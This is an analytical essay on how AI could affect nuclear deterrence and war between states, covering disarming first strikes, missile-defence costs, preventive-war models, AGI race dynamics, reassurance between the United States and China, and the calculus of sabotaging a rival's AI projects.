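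AI could help predict a missile's path, design lighter interceptors and tell real warheads from decoys. To recognize decoys, it would need reliable data about them, but rivals have good reason to hide what their decoys look like or to stage misleading tests. Decoys are also much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a missile defense system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and be able to stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

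Even if a defence could stop every ballistic missile, a rival could still deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean on its own. Fearon suggests that states facing a near-perfect missile defence would try to smuggle small nuclear devices into the defended country ahead of time, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Besides intercepting missiles, the attacker would therefore have to solve the very different problem of searching every ship and truck.

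### The arithmetic of a nearly perfect strike

The US Defense Department estimated China's arsenal at about 600 warheads in 2025. The table shows how many would survive attacks of varying effectiveness. It assumes that China launches every surviving warhead and that American defences have an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each one, which is far better than they could do today.

| Share of warheads destroyed | Warheads left | Average number that get through | Chance that at least one gets through |
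|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 95% | 30 | 3 | 96% |
| 99% | 6 | 0.6 | 47% |

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, summarises them as saying that even a 95 percent effective first strike would not change the stakes. Winter-Levy himself says that if a strike destroyed 90 percent of Russian or Chinese weapons, the rest would still devastate the United States.

The table assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others'. But warheads survive in groups, because an attacker that misses one submarine misses every warhead on board. A strike that destroys 99 percent of warheads on average might destroy all of them most of the time and leave dozens the rest of the time. Interceptors may also fail together if the same decoy fools them all. These correlations make a completely successful attack more likely than the table suggests, but they also make the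 failures much worse.

Fearon's main argument is that many things have to go right. If a plan has 1,000 essential steps and each has a 99.9 percent chance of success, the whole plan has a 37 percent chance, again assuming the steps are independent. For a 99 percent chance overall, each step would need to succeed about 99.999 percent of the time. An attacker can improve its odds with backups, such as a second warhead for each silo, so that not every step is essential. But backups don't help if they depend on the same mistake as the rest of the plan, such as a wrong count of the enemy's submarines.

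No one could find such a mistake by testing the whole plan in advance. Fearon contrasts the plan with a national air traffic system, which is also very complex, but which people can test and correct as they use it. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president would have to trust both the system and the people who vouched for it, and would learn whether they were right only by attacking.

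Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a stronger claim in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. As Fearon explains it, Geist thinks that combining data from many sensors well enough to locate every weapon may be computationally intractable, so that no computer could do it in a usable amount of time. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Computers often find good approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly, so intractability alone would not protect every submarine. It is a better reason to doubt that an attacker could be nearly certain of finding them all.

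Geist also argues that AI will help the side that is hiding. It could plan the movements of decoys, generate false signals and work out what an enemy's software is likely to mistake for a missile launcher. Lonergan cites Geist's description of AI as a "fog of war machine". This help seems especially important for a country that is behind in AI, because it may only need to confuse a more advanced system.

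Some people think a strike can be useful without being perfect. American policy has long included "damage limitation", which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible so that fewer can hit the United States. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. In the inequality, such a strike might hardly change $r$, but it would reduce $N$, the damage from retaliation.

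### Could AI make the attack affordable?

Part of the case that an attacker could prevent retaliation doesn't depend on AI. Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that better sensors, data analysis and underwater drones were making submarines easier to find, and that accurate missiles were making hardened targets easier to destroy. According to Pimpale, they noted that several countries already had shorter-range missiles that land within about 50 metres of their targets half the time. At that accuracy, a 5-kiloton warhead could destroy a silo, and at 10 to 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons would be enough.

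Smaller warheads would kill far fewer civilians. A 1986 simulation of an attack on American silos with 500-kiloton warheads estimated that fallout would kill between 2.2 million and 14.9 million people. Pimpale thinks that very accurate missiles could reduce the total to tens of thousands, which leaders might find easier to accept. But accuracy doesn't help against a submarine that the attacker can't find, so it would do little to prevent retaliation.

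Pimpale's main argument is about the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. The country building interceptors will lose a spending contest, because its rival can add missiles more cheaply. But if AI lowers the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival, without comparable AI, still pays $1 million per missile, the advantage shifts to the country building interceptors.

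These prices are made up, but the example depends on the interceptor becoming a hundred times cheaper. Pimpale predicts only that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper, which in his example would make the two weapons equally expensive. Real long-range missiles cost much more than $1 million, which helps his case, but they can also carry several warheads and many decoys.

Even a tenfold cut in costs is hard to reach. Pimpale bases his estimate partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work at no cost, the other 31 to 51 percent of spending would remain, so total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. A tenfold cut would require AI to also remove about 70 to 80 percent of the remaining costs,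 which include materials, manufacturing and launch operations.

Some of those costs could fall. Pimpale gives the example of a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing. It can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the manufacturer has to recover design and testing costs from a small number of sales. Costs that depend on concrete and manual labour would fall much less. Pimpale expects the price of a ground-based interceptor to drop from $70 million to about $3 million, but each one now sits in a silo that costs $21 million. The combined cost would fall from $91 million to about $24 million, a factor of less than four, unless several interceptors shared a site.

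He also proposes placing interceptors in orbit, where they could hit missiles shortly after launch, before the missiles release their warheads and decoys. Because most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given time, Pimpale supposes it would take 10,000 in orbit to stop one missile and 100,000 to stop ten fired together from the same place. He estimates that 100,000 would cost about $20 billion, assuming each one weighs 1,000 kilograms and costs $100,000 to make, and that launch costs $100 per kilogram, compared with about $1,600 now. A 1988 estimate for a similar American project implies a price of $0.88 million to $1.47 million per interceptor in today's money. The table compares the totals.

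| Assumptions for 100,000 interceptors | Launch | Manufacture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of Pimpale's prices | $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Today's launch price, his manufacturing price | $160 billion | $10 billion | $170 billion |
| His launch price, 1988 manufacturing price | $10 billion | $88–147 billion | $98–157 billion |
| Today's launch price, 1988 manufacturing price | $160 billion | $88–147 billion | $248–307 billion |

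The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence, so it could afford even the highest total if it spread the cost over several years. But the cost-exchange ratio looks bad for the attacker. At Pimpale's prices, each interceptor costs $200,000 to build and launch, so the extra 10,000 needed to stop one more missile from the same submarine would cost $2 billion, while the rival could probably add that missile for tens of millions. The real ratio might be less lopsided, because a submarine firing one missile a minute would give other interceptors time to move into range, and because the same interceptors can cover many launch sites that are far apart. That wide coverage makes the system more useful against scattered trucks than against submarines.

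Pimpale does not expect any defence to stop a full arsenal. His argument relies on earlier attacks reducing the retaliation to a few dozen warheads, and on other weapons sinking a surviving submarine soon after it fires. This is a reasonable way to combine imperfect systems, but if the attacker failed to find one or two submarines, the defence would have to stop many more warheads.

The argument also assumes that factories can build interceptors fast enough. Making 100,000 in three to five years would require 55 to 91 a day. Pimpale himself calls mass production a central uncertainty, because much of what factory workers know is not written down where an AI system could learn it. The attacker could test single interceptors, but not the whole system against a real attack with the rival's decoys.

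Meanwhile the rival would see the launches and could respond. Pimpale thinks the attacker would stay ahead because its better AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster. That may be true in software, but it is less convincing for countermeasures that don't require advanced AI, such as covering a road or building dummy trucks.

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI creates new military advantages faster than rivals can adapt. He is less worried about construction projects, which everyone can see, than about sudden improvements in how a country processes the intelligence it already collects. A rival might not know about such an improvement until it was too late. But the attacker's military would still need time to turn the improvement into a plan, and its leaders would have to trust that plan.

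### What a lower chance of retaliation would change

If AI cuts the chance of retaliation from 10 percent to 1 percent and everything else stays as in the original example, the expected value of attacking is 60 − 10 − 10 = 40. Peace is still worth 50, so the leader does not attack. The result is the same if the chance of retaliation stays at 10 percent but damage limitation reduces $N$ from 1,000 to 100.

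But the margin is much thinner than before. The leader would now attack if the value of peace fell below 40, rather than below −50 as in the original example. A rival without nuclear weapons would also be easier to defeat, which would raise $p$. The next table shows what happens if $p$ rises to 0.8.

| Case | Value of war | Value of peace | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of retaliation, $p = 0.6$ | −50 | 50 | No |
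| 1% chance of retaliation, $p = 0.6$ | 40 | 50 | No |
| 1% chance of retaliation, $p = 0.8$ | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| Estimate of 1% might be wrong, $p = 0.8$ | 11 | 50 | No |

In the last row, the leader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the advisers have made a serious mistake. Retaliation would be 50 percent likely in that case and 1 percent likely otherwise. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 1 percent + 0.1 × 50 percent = 5.9 percent, which is enough to deter the attack. This is why it matters that nobody can test a disarming strike. A leader with ordinary doubts about a secret plan would not need to find a specific flaw in it to be deterred, though an overconfident leader could miss the problem.

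The ability to disarm a rival could also make peace more attractive. Pimpale expects it to give a country enormous bargaining power even if the country never uses it, which would raise $Q$ for its leader. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had nuclear weapons, which Winter-Levy attributes partly to the public and moral objections that American leaders expected. But the United States had few bombs for much of that period, so its restraint is only a rough guide to what a country with a more complete advantage would do.

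### How fear of a disarming strike could make war more likely

Goldstein and Salib present the competition over AGI as a dilemma. If rivals can still retaliate, the country that gets AGI first will not rule the world. It might win proxy wars and push its rivals out of distant regions, but it could not safely invade them. If AGI threatens the rivals' ability to retaliate, they will take great risks to preserve that ability, and everyone will be in more danger regardless of who is ahead.

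An intermediate possibility is that a country gains the ability to destroy most of its rival's weapons but loses it after a few years, when the rival adapts. Nuclear deterrence would probably still hold. But neither side could be sure how many warheads would survive, so the rival would have much the same reasons to take risks as if its deterrent had failed.

Goldstein and Salib describe several measures a frightened government might take. It could allow more officers to order a nuclear launch, so that killing the president would not prevent one. It could build a "dead hand" that launches automatically unless someone keeps sending a signal to stop it. It could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. Each measure would make retaliation harder to stop, but would also make an accidental or unauthorised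 launch more likely.

Governments were already reacting to such fears before AI posed much of a threat to their weapons. American missile defence seems to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon. China's arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, and the US Defense Department expects it to reach around 1,000 by 2030. China has also moved towards launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before any warhead lands. Pimpale writes that fear of an American first strike was reportedly one of the reasons. He expects belief in an AI threat to push more states in the same direction, well before anyone builds the systems he describes.

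Launch on warning makes false alarms much more dangerous. Suppose a country has one convincing false alarm every twenty years. If it always waits for a nuclear explosion before retaliating, these alarms do no harm. If it instead launches in response to one in ten of them, the chance of an accidental nuclear war is 0.5 percent a year, or about 33 percent over eighty years. The country would run that risk even if its rival never became able to find its submarines.

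## Why a state might attack rather than accept a rival's lead in AI

A leader who fully understands the trade losses and nuclear risk of war could still attack if peace looks worse. Of the objections to the claim that a war over AI would be irrational, this is the hardest to answer, because it doesn't assume a reckless or badly informed leader.

In the original example, a state gains by attacking only if the value of peace, $Q$, is below −50, or below 40 if AI has cut the chance of retaliation to 1 percent. A leader who expected a rival to use advanced AI to subjugate their country might well value peace at less than that.

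War destroys a great deal, so the leading state should be able to offer its rival a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. Theorists of preventive war argue that the rival may still expect peace to lead to its subjugation, because the leading state can't convince it that the offer will be honored.

### The commitment problem

Fearon illustrates the problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace, and a gunslinger who trusts wrongly will be killed before he can punish the betrayal. Better information would not help, because each already knows exactly what the other wants.

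States can face the same problem if striking first gives a large enough advantage. Suppose state A wins 70 percent of the time if it strikes first and 40 percent of the time if B does, and war costs each side the equivalent of 10 percent of what is at stake. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 60 percent of the stakes, and B only if it gets at least 50 percent. Those shares add up to 110 percent, so no division can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that leaders often see their situation this way. He notes that even in July 1914, they began to worry about striking first only late in the crisis. He thinks such advantages mostly make other causes of war worse, by leaving fewer agreements that both sides would keep.

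In preventive war, which Fearon considers more common, the problem is a change in relative strength. A declining state can gain more by fighting now than later, so a rising state that wants peace has to compensate it for waiting. If the change is large, much of that compensation must come later, when the rising state will be strong enough to stop providing it. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would prefer a guarantee against such exploitation to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

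Powell (2006) worked out when this leads to war. In a simplified, two-period version of his model, two states share benefits worth 10 in a short first period and 90 in a long second one. A war in either period destroys 20 percent of whatever is still at stake, and the winner keeps the rest. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war in the first period.

1. If it fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48.
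2. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most 10 in the first period, which is everything there is.
3. In the second period, the rising state won't accept less than it could expect from a war. If its chance of winning has grown from 40 to 90 percent, it could expect 0.9 × 72 = 64.8, which leaves at most 25.2 for the declining state.
4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 10 + 25.2 = 35.2, so the declining state fights.

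War now would give the declining state an expected 48 and the rising state 32, so both would prefer to split the full 100 into 55 and 45. But to receive its 55, the declining state would need 45 in the second period. That would leave the rising state with 45 when it could expect 64.8 from a war, so it would break the agreement. Both states know this from the start. If the rising state's chance of winning had stayed at 40 percent, waiting could have been worth up to 71.2 to the declining state, and the two could have made a deal.

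Only one state can have a decisive lead in AI. Powell shows that an indivisible prize is not enough by itself to cause war. Two states with a 60 and a 40 percent chance of winning the prize in a war would both do better by drawing lots with the same odds, because they would avoid the damage of fighting. But no one could make the loser accept the result.

When the future matters much more than the present, Powell's condition for preventive war reduces to

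$$\Delta(1 - d) > d$$

where $\Delta$ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and $d$ is the share of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys 20 percent, an increase of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If it destroys half or more, no increase is large enough, because a probability can't rise by more than 100 points. By this reasoning, a nuclear war would be much too destructive to fight for preventive reasons.

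However, the formula assumes that a later war would be just as destructive. Suppose AI would let the rising state win later with hardly any losses, for example by disarming its rival. The declining state could then expect to keep almost nothing by waiting, so it might prefer a war that offered even a small chance of keeping something. This reasoning assumes that total submission is no better than losing a nuclear war. Whether a leader would agree depends on what submission involves.

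### Three losses that people call existential

Writers on AI often call a rival's lead an existential threat, but they use the term for very different losses. A state could lose its rank as a great power, as Britain did after 1945, and remain rich and independent. Its regime could fall, as the Soviet regime did in 1991, while nearly all its people survived. Or most of its population could die, either because the rival used new weapons against them or because it lost control of its AI.

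Comparing these losses with the cost of war requires a small change to the earlier inequality, which counts a failed war as worth zero before costs. A leader who attacks a rival to stop its AI project and fails will still face the danger that prompted the attack. Let $L$ be the loss that the leader fears, and $x$ the chance that it will happen if nobody stops the rival. A preventive attack gains the leader only the loss it averts, so it pays when

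$$p \times x \times L > T + rN$$

This test is stricter than the one in the first section, where a leader who valued peace at −100 attacked. If stopping the rival would restore the value of peace to 50, a successful attack averts a loss of 150. With a 60 percent chance of success, the expected benefit is 90, which is less than the expected cost of 110, so the leader doesn't attack.

The next table keeps $p$ at 0.6, $T$ at 10 and $N$ at 1,000, and gives each kind of loss an illustrative size. It shows how likely a leader would have to consider each loss before attacking looked better than accepting the rival's lead.

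| What the leader expects to lose | Size of the loss | 1% chance of retaliation | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power rank | 40 | 83% | Never pays | Never pays |
| The regime | 300 | 11% | 61% | Never pays |
| Most of the population | 1,000 | 3% | 18% | 85% |

Keeping great-power rank is not worth a 10 percent chance of nuclear retaliation, even for a state that is otherwise certain to lose it. Preventing the fall of the regime could be worth that risk, but only to a leader who thinks the fall is more likely than not. Only preventing the destruction of the population could justify an attack with a 50 percent chance of nuclear retaliation. The last row probably understates the temptation to attack, since nuclear retaliation would add little to the losses of a country whose population would die anyway.

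The table assumes that the leader cares about the country as a whole. A dictator who cares only about staying in power would lose about the same from a nuclear war as from a revolution. Leaving trade aside, that dictator would attack whenever $p \times x$ was greater than $r$. With a 10 percent chance of retaliation, a 17 percent chance of losing power would be enough to prompt an attack, compared with 61 percent in the table. The officers who would have to carry out the attack might disagree, because many of them could expect to survive a change of regime.

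### Would a rival's AI project look that dangerous?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state could attack a rival to stop it from building superintelligence first. They are responding to the proposal that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China does. Supporters of this race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. If both assumptions are true, Chinese and Russian leaders should expect a successful American project to cancel out their nuclear deterrents, which would give them a reason to risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded.

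Some American rhetoric would add to fears in Beijing and Moscow. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hoped that AI would give democracies "robust military superiority" and lead to an "eternal 1991", which people in those capitals would associate with the collapse of the Soviet Union.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't realise how important the technology is, the project stayed secret, or rivals thought they could still win. Ignorance would contradict the assumption that governments understand the technology, and a project of that size would be very hard to hide. A rival that thinks it can still win must be close behind, so the United States can't be confident of winning either.

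Katzke and Futerman adopt the two assumptions without defending them, to show that people who use them to justify a race can't also expect it to stay peaceful. They make a good case for that. But a government that cares most about survival also has a strong reason to avoid nuclear war. For the argument to hold, the military advantage would also have to arrive too suddenly for rivals to match, yet with enough warning for them to attack in time.

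Burdette and Demelash studied what would push a state towards preventive attack. Clark quotes their four variables in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, and they correspond closely to the terms of the inequality. The expected shift in the balance of power determines the loss $L$. The effectiveness of an attack is $p$, and its costs are $T$ and $rN$. How inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including the chance that a stronger rival would make excessive demands, affects $x$.

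Burdette and Demelash think leaders might attack, but only if they believed that AGI would shift the balance of power decisively and permanently, that this would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them, and that force could prevent the shift without causing a general war.

A retitled version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the low estimate of the risk of war and the finding that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One possible reason, based on the inequality, is that a state that already has AGI might attack more effectively and with less fear of retaliation. With $p$ at 0.9 and $r$ at 1 percent, it would attack to avert any expected loss above 22, whereas the leader in the base case would attack only to avert one above 183. But a state that loses a monopoly usually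 just has an equal again, so it has less to fear than a state that expects subjugation.

Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks the risk of conflict depends mainly on whether leaders become "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI will transform the world. This puts people who advise governments in a dilemma, because officials need to understand what powerful AI might do, but those most impressed by it may also be the most willing to attack a rival's project.

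Simulations provide a little evidence for this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes exercises about how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. But an aggressive response need not be military, and the participants didn't have to live with the consequences of their choices.

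### Why a shared catastrophe might not deter

Nuclear deterrence becomes stronger as the expected damage grows. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this does not hold in a race to build AGI. The paper models when a state would deploy an AI system that might cause a global catastrophe, not when it would go to war. But Tan compares deployment to a nuclear first strike, which helps show what deterrence depends on.

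Let $V$ be the value of the prize, $I$ the cost of acting, $D$ the damage from a catastrophe and $q$ the chance that a first strike succeeds. A state that doesn't strike gets zero. Striking is worth $qV - (1 - q)D - I$, so the state should strike only if the prize is worth more than

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1 - q)D}{q}$$

With $I = 10$, $q = 0.6$ and $D = 1000$, the prize would have to be worth more than 683. If the damage doubles to 2,000, the threshold rises to 1,350.

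In the AI race, $q$ is instead the chance that the deployed AI works safely. The state that deploys first, the leader, gets most of the prize if the AI is safe, and the follower gets a share $S$. If the AI isn't safe, both suffer the catastrophe:

$$\text{Leader: } (1 - S)qV - (1 - q)D - I$$

$$\text{Follower: } SqV - (1 - q)D$$

A state prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is larger than the follower's. The catastrophe term is the same for both, so it cancels out, and the threshold becomes

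$$V^* = \frac{I}{(1 - 2S)q}$$

If the winner takes everything ($S = 0$), each state will deploy for any prize worth more than about 17, no matter how large $D$ is. But the prize must be worth more than 683 for states to be better off than if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because states in it deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. The region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

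The result depends on the assumption that the loser can't retaliate, which Tan justifies by assuming that safe AGI would give the winner complete dominance in every domain. Weisiger (2025) disputes this in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. He thinks nuclear weapons will continue to protect the core interests of the states that have them, because they are easier to hide than to find and one successful hit could do intolerable damage.

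A small addition to Tan's model shows how much this matters. Suppose the loser still has a 10 percent chance of retaliating after the winner's AI works, and that retaliation would do 1,000 in damage to the winner alone. The threshold then rises by 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. Or suppose the loser never retaliates, but its nuclear weapons let it keep its territory and government, which make up 40 percent of the prize.

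| Case | Threshold if $D = 1000$ | Threshold if $D = 2000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear first strike | 683 | 1,350 |
| AI race, winner takes everything | 17 | 17 |
| AI race, loser keeps 40 percent | 83 | 83 |
| AI race, loser might retaliate | 117 | 117 |

In the last two cases, deterrence comes from a cost that falls on the winner or from a smaller gap between winning and losing. The shared catastrophe still deters nobody. Tan's own proposals work the same way. He would make the deploying state post money it would forfeit if it skipped safety certification, or make it share the prize with the follower.

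A state's threat to launch nuclear weapons is hard to believe if a rival has only deployed an AI system, but much easier to believe if the rival uses its lead to invade the state or overthrow its government. So a nuclear-armed state that has fallen behind in AI could probably prevent the worst uses of a rival's lead, provided that its weapons remain secure.

Tan also assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy. If both waited, neither would face a catastrophe, and each would get zero instead of an expected loss. He contrasts his model with RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of being first. He argues that the race has already begun, so each state must expect the other to continue. Katzke and Futerman think each state would prefer restraint but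 will race if it believes the other will. If they are right, $D$ matters again once each state can verify that the other has stopped.

In the model, a state might also go to war because it thinks its rival's AI is less safe than its own, even if it has no wish to dominate. Suppose it gives its own AI a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only a 50 percent chance. With $D = 1000$, deploying first seems to prevent an expected loss of 100 from the rival's less careful work, so the state would deploy even if the AI had no value to it. It might attack the rival's project for the same reason. By the earlier table, a 10 percent chance of losing the population would justify an attack with a 1 percent chance of retaliation, but not one with a 10 percent chance.

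### What a lagging state would have to believe

A state that is behind in AI can't be sure that its rival's lead will ruin it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things its leaders might doubt: that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy their country's independence. If the leaders gave the first a 50 percent chance, and each of the others a 50 percent chance if those before it were true, the chance of all three would be 12.5 percent. That is far below the 61 percent in the table for a leader who fears the fall of the regime and faces a 10 percent chance of retaliation, but slightly above the 11 percent for a 1 percent chance.

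Analysts disagree about whether AI would bring dominance. OscarD thinks a country that alone develops superintelligence would have a more than 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Weisiger expects much smaller gains, because armies disperse, hide and adapt, so even a perfectly planned attack on a prepared defence would bring serious losses. Germany's victory over France in 1940 was a gamble that could have ended with the attackers cut off, and a smarter planner could have found the best gamble but not removed the risk. Weisiger adds that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq. These are good reasons to doubt that AI would make conquest quick, but they are less reassuring to a government that fears its economy will fall hopelessly behind.

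Whether China would attack depends more on what its leaders believe than on which analyst is right. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will follow American AI development closely and competently. It also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. This scepticism makes a preventive attack less likely for now, but it could also mean that Chinese leaders change their minds suddenly and late, when they have little time to consider anything except force.

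A lagging state might also expect to catch up. Mueller, for example, suggests that China could let the Americans arrive first and then copy them. Suppose a state in a subordinate position would lose 10 a year for thirty years, or 300 in total. If its rival's lead lasted only three years, it would lose 30, and avoiding even a certain loss of that size isn't worth a 10 percent chance of retaliation. But the leading state might use those three years to make its position permanent.

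Uncertainty about a rival's progress can also cause wars. OscarD points out that satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms run on it or how capable the resulting AI is. In 2014, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that a state usually won't begin a weapons programme if its rival would notice and attack. War becomes more likely when the rival can't see clearly what the state is doing, and the rival may even attack a programme that doesn't exist. A lagging government that can't measure its rival's AI progress might therefore attack too early, although it would also find it harder to know what to hit.

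An attack is hard to reverse, and a government that waits a year may learn that it has nothing to fear from its rival. Waiting is most attractive when the rival's progress is slow. If leaders think AI could improve itself and transform the balance of power within months, they may feel they have to act on the information they already have.

### Reassuring the rival

A state that fears domination might attack, so the leader in AI could try to convince it that it won't be dominated. Patell and Guest call this a strategy of restraint. They ask how the United States could show that it would not threaten another country's survival even if its AI made that easy. Restraint would serve the United States' own interests, since a preventive war would do great harm to the country even if it won.

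A government's promise not to dominate its rivals is weak evidence, because a government that planned to dominate them would make the same promise. The usual remedy is a costly signal, an action that an insincere government would be unwilling to take. Patell and Guest use game theory to show why sending such a signal is difficult in this case. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 300 by dominating its rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing.

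- **Spending 50 now on a gesture of goodwill.** Both governments would pay to avoid a preventive war, and the aggressive one has even more reason to, because peace gives it time to become dominant. The rival learns nothing.
- **Making a public promise that would cost 50 in reputation to break.** The aggressive government would break it and still come out 250 ahead.
- **Placing assets worth more than 300 with a third party, which would keep them if the government broke its promise.** This could work if the assets kept their value and the government couldn't take them back by force.

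Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them. But they call such ideas speculative, and no American government seems likely to agree to this soon.

Two features of advanced AI make all these signals less convincing. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem. A penalty that looks enormous today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer, and a country that dominates the world has less reason to care about its reputation. The second is the type shift problem. A country's leaders may change, and so may their aims, especially once they have more power than any government has had before. Even if an American president makes a sincere promise, a rival can infer little from it about how the next president will act.

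A stronger approach would make domination technically impossible. AI systems might be built to refuse to help with it, or missiles to disable themselves on entering a rival's airspace. The rival would have to verify that nobody had removed these limits or built a secret system without them. Even if the limits held, AI could help invent weapons that work without it, or help build a successor that lacks the same limits.

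The United States could take some smaller measures sooner. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI systems should behave, give Congress more say over the use of force, or allow closer oversight of secret weapons programmes. Some of these could backfire. For example, a rival might take new rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons were close.

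Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reassuring a rival that is unsure, because its estimate then has to change only a little. In the earlier example, three 50 percent chances multiplied to 12.5 percent. The last of these was the chance that the United States would abuse its advantage. If American restraint lowered it to 30 percent, the combined chance would fall to 7.5 percent. That is below the 11 percent threshold at which a leader who feared for the regime would attack if the chance of retaliation were 1 percent.

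Tan's proposal to share the prize also faces the commitment problem. With the numbers used above, removing the suicide region would require guaranteeing the follower about 49 percent of the prize. The winner would have to hand over this share after becoming strong enough to refuse. A treaty would help only if something still forced the winner to comply, such as the loser's nuclear weapons.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND favours mutual restraint and assurance over threats of preventive attack, such as those in the MAIM proposal. He also wants both countries to become more resilient. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI rather than on winning the race, partly by preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. If resilience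 makes a country confident that it could survive coming second, it doesn't have to trust the winner's promises. But defences can look threatening, particularly missile defences that could also support a disarming strike.

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while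 China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

By Patell and Guest's standard, these assurances are mostly non-binding talk. Keeping humans involved in military decisions could prevent some accidents, but it doesn't limit what those humans may decide to do with a large lead. The talks also set no penalty for either country if it broke its word. The American rule of 16 November on AI chips for data centres abroad, issued in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, gave Chinese leaders more concrete evidence of American intentions than anything the presidents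 said about guardrails.

The dialogue may still be useful. Patell and Guest expect regular meetings to let the two sides negotiate stronger commitments later, and to give each side repeated evidence about whether the other's aims are changing. Meetings can also help a government find out whether its rival believes its assurances. Otherwise, it might discover the rival's doubts only when the rival attacked.

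## Limited attacks on a rival's AI projects

A state that fears a rival's lead in AI could try to slow the rival down without starting a major war, using a cyberattack, covert sabotage or a few missile strikes. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller calls preventive attack the path to conflict most relevant to the race for AGI. MAD offers little protection against milder preventive attacks, because an attacker can count on most leaders not to start a nuclear war over a damaged data centre.

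### Why MAD may not deter sabotage

Suppose a leader thinks a rival's AI project, if nobody stops it, has a 20 percent chance of causing a loss of 300, for an expected loss of 60. A large missile attack would have a 60 percent chance of stopping the project, but it would cost 10 in lost trade and carry a 10 percent chance of nuclear retaliation. Sabotage would have only a 20 percent chance of stopping the project, but the rival would have a 50 percent chance of identifying the attacker and cutting off trade, so the expected loss of trade would fall to 5.

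| Attack | Chance of nuclear retaliation | Expected loss averted | Expected cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large missile attack | 10% | 36 | 110 | No |
| Sabotage | 0.1% | 12 | 6 | Yes |
| Sabotage | 1% | 12 | 15 | No |

Sabotage is worthwhile in this case if the chance of nuclear retaliation is below 0.7 percent. Nobody can estimate such a small risk accurately, so sensible advisers could disagree about whether to go ahead.

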